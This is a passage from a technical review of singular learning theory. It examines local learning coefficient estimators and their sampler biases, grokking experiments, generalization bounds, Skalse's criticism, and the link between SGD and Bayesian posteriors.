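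Okuno and Yano also used seven real regression data sets with 208 to 949 observations and networks with 700 to 1,800 parameters. The training loss plus the Langevin estimate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with ten-fold cross-validation, compared with −0.75 for the training loss alone. The change of sign is encouraging, but seven data sets is a small sample. The cross-validation was also imperfect because each refit started from parameters trained on all the data, including the held-out part. This probably made the cross-validated loss too low, which may be why the Langevin estimate was higher on six of the seven data sets.

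## Networks trained by gradient descent

The results on the learning coefficient λ and the singular fluctuation ν concern posteriors, which people rarely compute for large networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly updates the parameters using the gradient on small random batches of data, instead produces a single parameter vector. The gap between that vector's training and generalization error depends on how training reached it.

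At the tip of the cone with ten parameters and width c = 1, for example, the gap would be 2.2/n if SGD behaved like a draw from the posterior and 8.0/n if it found the exact maximum likelihood estimate. Knowing λ is not enough to calculate either number. Even so, most work on trained networks has concentrated on λ, because it can be defined and estimated near a single parameter.

### A learning coefficient for one parameter

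*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts the definition of λ to the neighbourhood of one parameter w*, which must be a local minimum of the expected loss L. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). For small ε, V(ε) shrinks in the same way as the prior mass near the truth, but with its own exponent λ(w*), the local learning coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ(w*), so specifying a parameter in the smaller volume takes about λ(w*) more bits. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient among the best parameters.

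Parameters with the same loss can have different local learning coefficients. For example, the loss a²b⁴ is zero on both axes, but near (0, 1) it behaves like a², so λ(w*) = ½, and near (1, 0) it behaves like b⁴, so λ(w*) = ¼. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves these values, whereas rescaling a parameter changes the second derivatives of the loss.

### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues adapt Watanabe's WBIC, in which the average of nK(w) is about λ/β at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. They keep the samples near w* with a density proportional to

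exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where Lₙ is the training loss and γ sets the strength of the pull toward w*. The estimate is the scaled average rise in loss:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (⟨Lₙ(w)⟩ − Lₙ(w*))

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. Langevin sampling with small-batch gradients generates the samples, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

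Deep linear networks are the main test of how accurate estimates of λ are, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ. Lau and colleagues estimated λ for more than 500 random networks with 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the exact values. They stayed accurate when SGD had found the minimum, even though the same training data was then used both to find the minimum and to estimate λ. But Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size range and based their recommended settings mostly on these same networks. No comparable check exists for large nonlinear networks.

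### How the sampler's settings affect the estimate

Suppose the loss is quadratic in some direction, with curvature h. This direction should contribute ½ to the estimate. With the pull toward w*, a sampler that runs long enough gives

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ))

so the estimate leaves out directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ). A large γ hides the local geometry, while a small one lets the sampler drift to other minima. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the same compromise: the sampled region has to be wide enough to capture the minimum but not its neighbours.

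A short run omits much more. After t steps of size ε, a direction with curvature h contributes only about ½(1 − exp(−εnβht)). For one of their image networks, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps. A direction with curvature 1 then contributes 94 percent of its ½, one with curvature 0.1 contributes 24 percent, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 3 percent. With these settings, the estimate is closer to a count of strongly curved directions than to the exponent in the definition. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warn that the estimate can be far too low even when the loss is rising only slowly. Steps that are too large cause an overestimate or make the sampler diverge.

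This probably explains an odd result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates for polynomials of degree up to 1,000 were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, so restricting the inputs to an interval cannot make the model singular, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion. But if all inputs lie between −½ and ½, x¹⁰⁰ is never larger than 10⁻³⁰, so the loss is almost flat in most directions and the sampler misses them. For products of two low-rank matrices, Lakkapragada's estimates depended on the rank in the right way, but the fitted coefficients were about 14 percent too small.

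The estimator also assumes that w* is a minimum, but a network in the middle of training has not reached one. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of an exactly linear loss with gradient g. The sampler moves downhill, so the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 4,620, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the estimate is −21, even though the loss has no curvature.

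One alternative uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. In the simplest case, nβK(w) has a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both λ, so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss also estimates λ and requires no reference loss. A slope also distorts this estimate, by +21 in the same example. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise, which accounted for 77.5 percent of the measured variance in Cai's networks for handwritten digits after 40 epochs of training. The uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five training runs, but after Cai subtracted the noise, the estimate in every run reached a low point in mid-training and then rose.

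*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull toward w* ad hoc and proposes a different measure, the volume of nearby parameters whose predictions stay close to those of the trained network. This measure does not require the trained network to be at a minimum, and a small number of samples gives a reasonable estimate of it.

### Image networks with the same training loss

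Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). They changed one setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. Most networks reached a training loss near zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying trained networks, cites λ̂'s ability to distinguish models with similar training losses.

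The pattern is consistent, but part of it may only reflect how far training has progressed. A classifier that already gets every training image right can still become more confident, and the curvature of its log loss then falls roughly in proportion to the loss. When the training loss falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the curvature becomes about ten times smaller, although the two losses look much the same on a plot. A higher learning rate may therefore lower λ̂ simply because training gets further in the same number of steps. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because a stronger penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂, even though it limits confidence.

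Lau and colleagues state that they cannot calibrate these estimates because they do not know the true values, and they recommend comparing only networks that share a context. They do not predict test error from λ̂.

### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts held-out data badly for a long time, and then suddenly predicts it well, while its training accuracy hardly changes. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the network moves from a memorizing solution with a high local learning coefficient to a generalizing solution with a lower one.

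Networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation were trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds, λ̂, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed. The trace of the matrix of second derivatives, a common measure of sharpness, followed λ̂ through the transition but then began to rise while λ̂ continued to fall. Accuracy had stopped changing by then, so sharpness and λ̂ ranked equally accurate networks in opposite orders.

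Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in both stages, but these do not establish the ordering. For a memorizing network with K hidden units, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, here 2,783 and 27,136. For a generic solution after the network has learned useful features, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, here 80,896. The generalizing value is thus about three times the largest memorizing value, whereas the explanation requires it to be smaller.

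The first formula applies to a model with fixed incoming weights and counts only the outgoing ones, whereas the second counts all the weights, minus one per unit for rescaling. Cullen and colleagues call the second formula a reference value and note that λ is lower if the solution has fewer distinct units. With fewer than about 340 distinct units out of 1,024, λ would drop below the upper memorizing bound. The evidence for the ordering therefore comes from the measured curve.

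The analysis also treats a fixed data set as the whole distribution. Both solutions then have a loss near zero, and this loss does not measure accuracy on number pairs outside the data set. The observation that λ̂ falls as this accuracy rises is useful, but it does not follow from the λ/n law.

Lakkapragada tested whether such quantities could predict how long the transition takes. The hypothesis came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy, and it replaces that energy with the change in nLₙ + λ log n between the memorizing and the generalizing network. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the relation had the expected direction but a weak fit. In 60 small networks that pass through several transitions, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect a transition, and Lakkapragada called the result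 inconclusive.

A weak fit is not surprising, because in chemistry the reaction rate depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada lists estimating such a barrier as future work.

### A bound without a posterior

Some theorems about the local coefficient do not involve a posterior at all. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, first prove that at any local minimum w* of an analytic expected loss,

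rank ∇²L(w*) ≤ 2λ(w*)

The rank of this matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is the number of directions in which the loss curves upward. If the rank is r, there are coordinates u and v near w*, with r components in u, such that the excess loss is ‖u‖² plus a nonnegative function of v. The term ‖u‖² alone would give λ = r/2. Adding a nonnegative term cannot enlarge the low-loss region, so λ is at least r/2.

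One of their examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, whose true matrix has rank 1. They compare three parameters that produce exactly this matrix, with local learning coefficients λ of 7, 10.5 and 7 and Hessian ranks of 14, 21 and 12. At the third parameter, the rank is less than 2λ because the loss also rises in directions where it has no quadratic term.

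Their second theorem concerns covering numbers. The covering number of a set of functions at radius τ is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the set to lie within τ of one of them. If it is small, the training loss is close to the expected loss for all members at once. For the losses of all parameters within a distance δ of a best parameter w₀, Muta and Imaizumi prove that the covering number is at most

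(1 + 2M/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w₀)) for τ > Cδ²

where M bounds how quickly the loss changes along the curved directions and C is a constant. For a trained parameter ŵ in this neighbourhood, it follows that

L(ŵ) ≤ Lₙ(ŵ) + 96 √(2λ(w₀)MB/n) + Cδ² + η

with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)). B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood, η is any positive number, and C is a larger constant than before.

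The result applies to any training method, but only under four assumptions:

- The model is realizable, in the sense that some parameter achieves the lowest expected loss of any function.
- The loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The covariance of the gradient at w₀ is at most a constant times the Hessian. This is true of log loss in a realizable model.
- The trained parameter lies in the small neighbourhood of w₀.

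The last assumption is very strong. The expected loss rises at most quadratically near its minimum, so any parameter within δ of w₀ already has an excess loss of at most order δ². The theorem therefore assumes that training found a nearly optimal network. It does not compare such a network with one that memorizes the training data, which need not be near any minimizer of the expected loss.

The coefficient λ also matters less than the formula suggests, because the proof first obtains a covering bound with the Hessian rank r as the exponent, then replaces r with the larger number 2λ. A bound stated with r would be at least as tight. The constants are so large that with λ = 10, M = B = 1 and n = 50,000, the square-root term is 1.92, almost twice the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 18 million observations.

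Muta and Imaizumi also estimated λ for small networks that compute the zero function. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The results for ReLU did not clearly support this bound.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In the best-known criticism of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that a Bayesian learner's preferences among functions depend on its prior over parameters and on the map from parameters to functions. The general theorems hold for almost any prior and map, so they cannot explain why neural networks in particular tend to learn functions that generalize. A low coefficient means that many parameters near w* give almost the same loss, but the function need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

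Skalse's example is a fourth-degree polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. By the sum and product rules, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to λ whether its true value is zero or not, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and the function x⁴. Skalse wrongly claims that x⁴ has a lower λ, so that the learner would prefer the more complicated function. The multiplicity is larger for the constant function, which slightly favours it.

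A model with one parameter is enough to show that the general claim is still correct. Its output is (1 + w³)x⁴ plus noise. The function x⁴ corresponds to w = 0, where the loss rises like w⁶ and λ is 1/6. The zero function corresponds to w = −1, where λ is 1/2.

Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the local coefficient, distinguished two questions in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is how a model with far more parameters than classical theory allows can generalize at all. Murfet thought singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open problems such as the relation between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks do generalize on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer this and that some popular accounts had given readers the impression that it does. He thought the theory still makes progress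 by reducing the second question to why λ is low for such networks and data.

Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial but expected to learn more by studying the map from parameters to functions directly. In his view, simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones, and SGD is roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that this alternative is itself a study of singular models and could count as part of the theory, so the dispute is partly about what the theory's name covers.

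### Does SGD sample from a posterior?

Skalse rejected the more common objection, that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, arguing that the two give similar results in experiments. Some supporters of the theory are less confident. Dmitry Vaintrob, another commenter on the same post, wrote that the difference matters much more than many people realize, because it is needed to explain why networks trained on modular addition sometimes only memorize. For example, two thirds of Lakkapragada's runs had not grokked when training ended. If the posterior strongly favours the generalizing solution, those networks were not typical draws from it.

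Even an exact posterior for a very large network may not follow the asymptotic formula at realistic amounts of data, as Vaintrob later argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*.

The best evidence for a connection comes from an intervention. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks whether the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the local coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the examples to raise the coefficient of one solution. After retraining, the share of networks that used each algorithm shifted as predicted.

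This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though changing the data can affect training in other ways. The most influential examples were sequences that are almost nested or almost equal in number, and these could affect SGD directly. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

### Ranking and prediction

The posterior favours the solution with the smaller nLₙ + λ log n. With 50,000 observations, a difference of 10 in λ has the same effect as a difference of 0.0022 in the training loss Lₙ. So even for the posterior, λ ranks solutions only if their training losses are nearly equal.

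A lower coefficient also does not always mean a lower test error. The three linear networks that compute the same matrix make identical predictions, yet their coefficients range from 7 to 10.5. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalized. In a sine-wave regression that Lakkapragada mentions only in a footnote, a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower λ̂ than a small model that generalized.

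The favourable results all compare networks with the same architecture, the same sampler settings and similar training losses. Under those conditions λ̂ has ranked solutions usefully, but nobody has shown that it gives the size of the test error or of the generalization gap. Okuno and Yano's Langevin estimate of the functional variance is better suited to that purpose because it estimates the gap itself.
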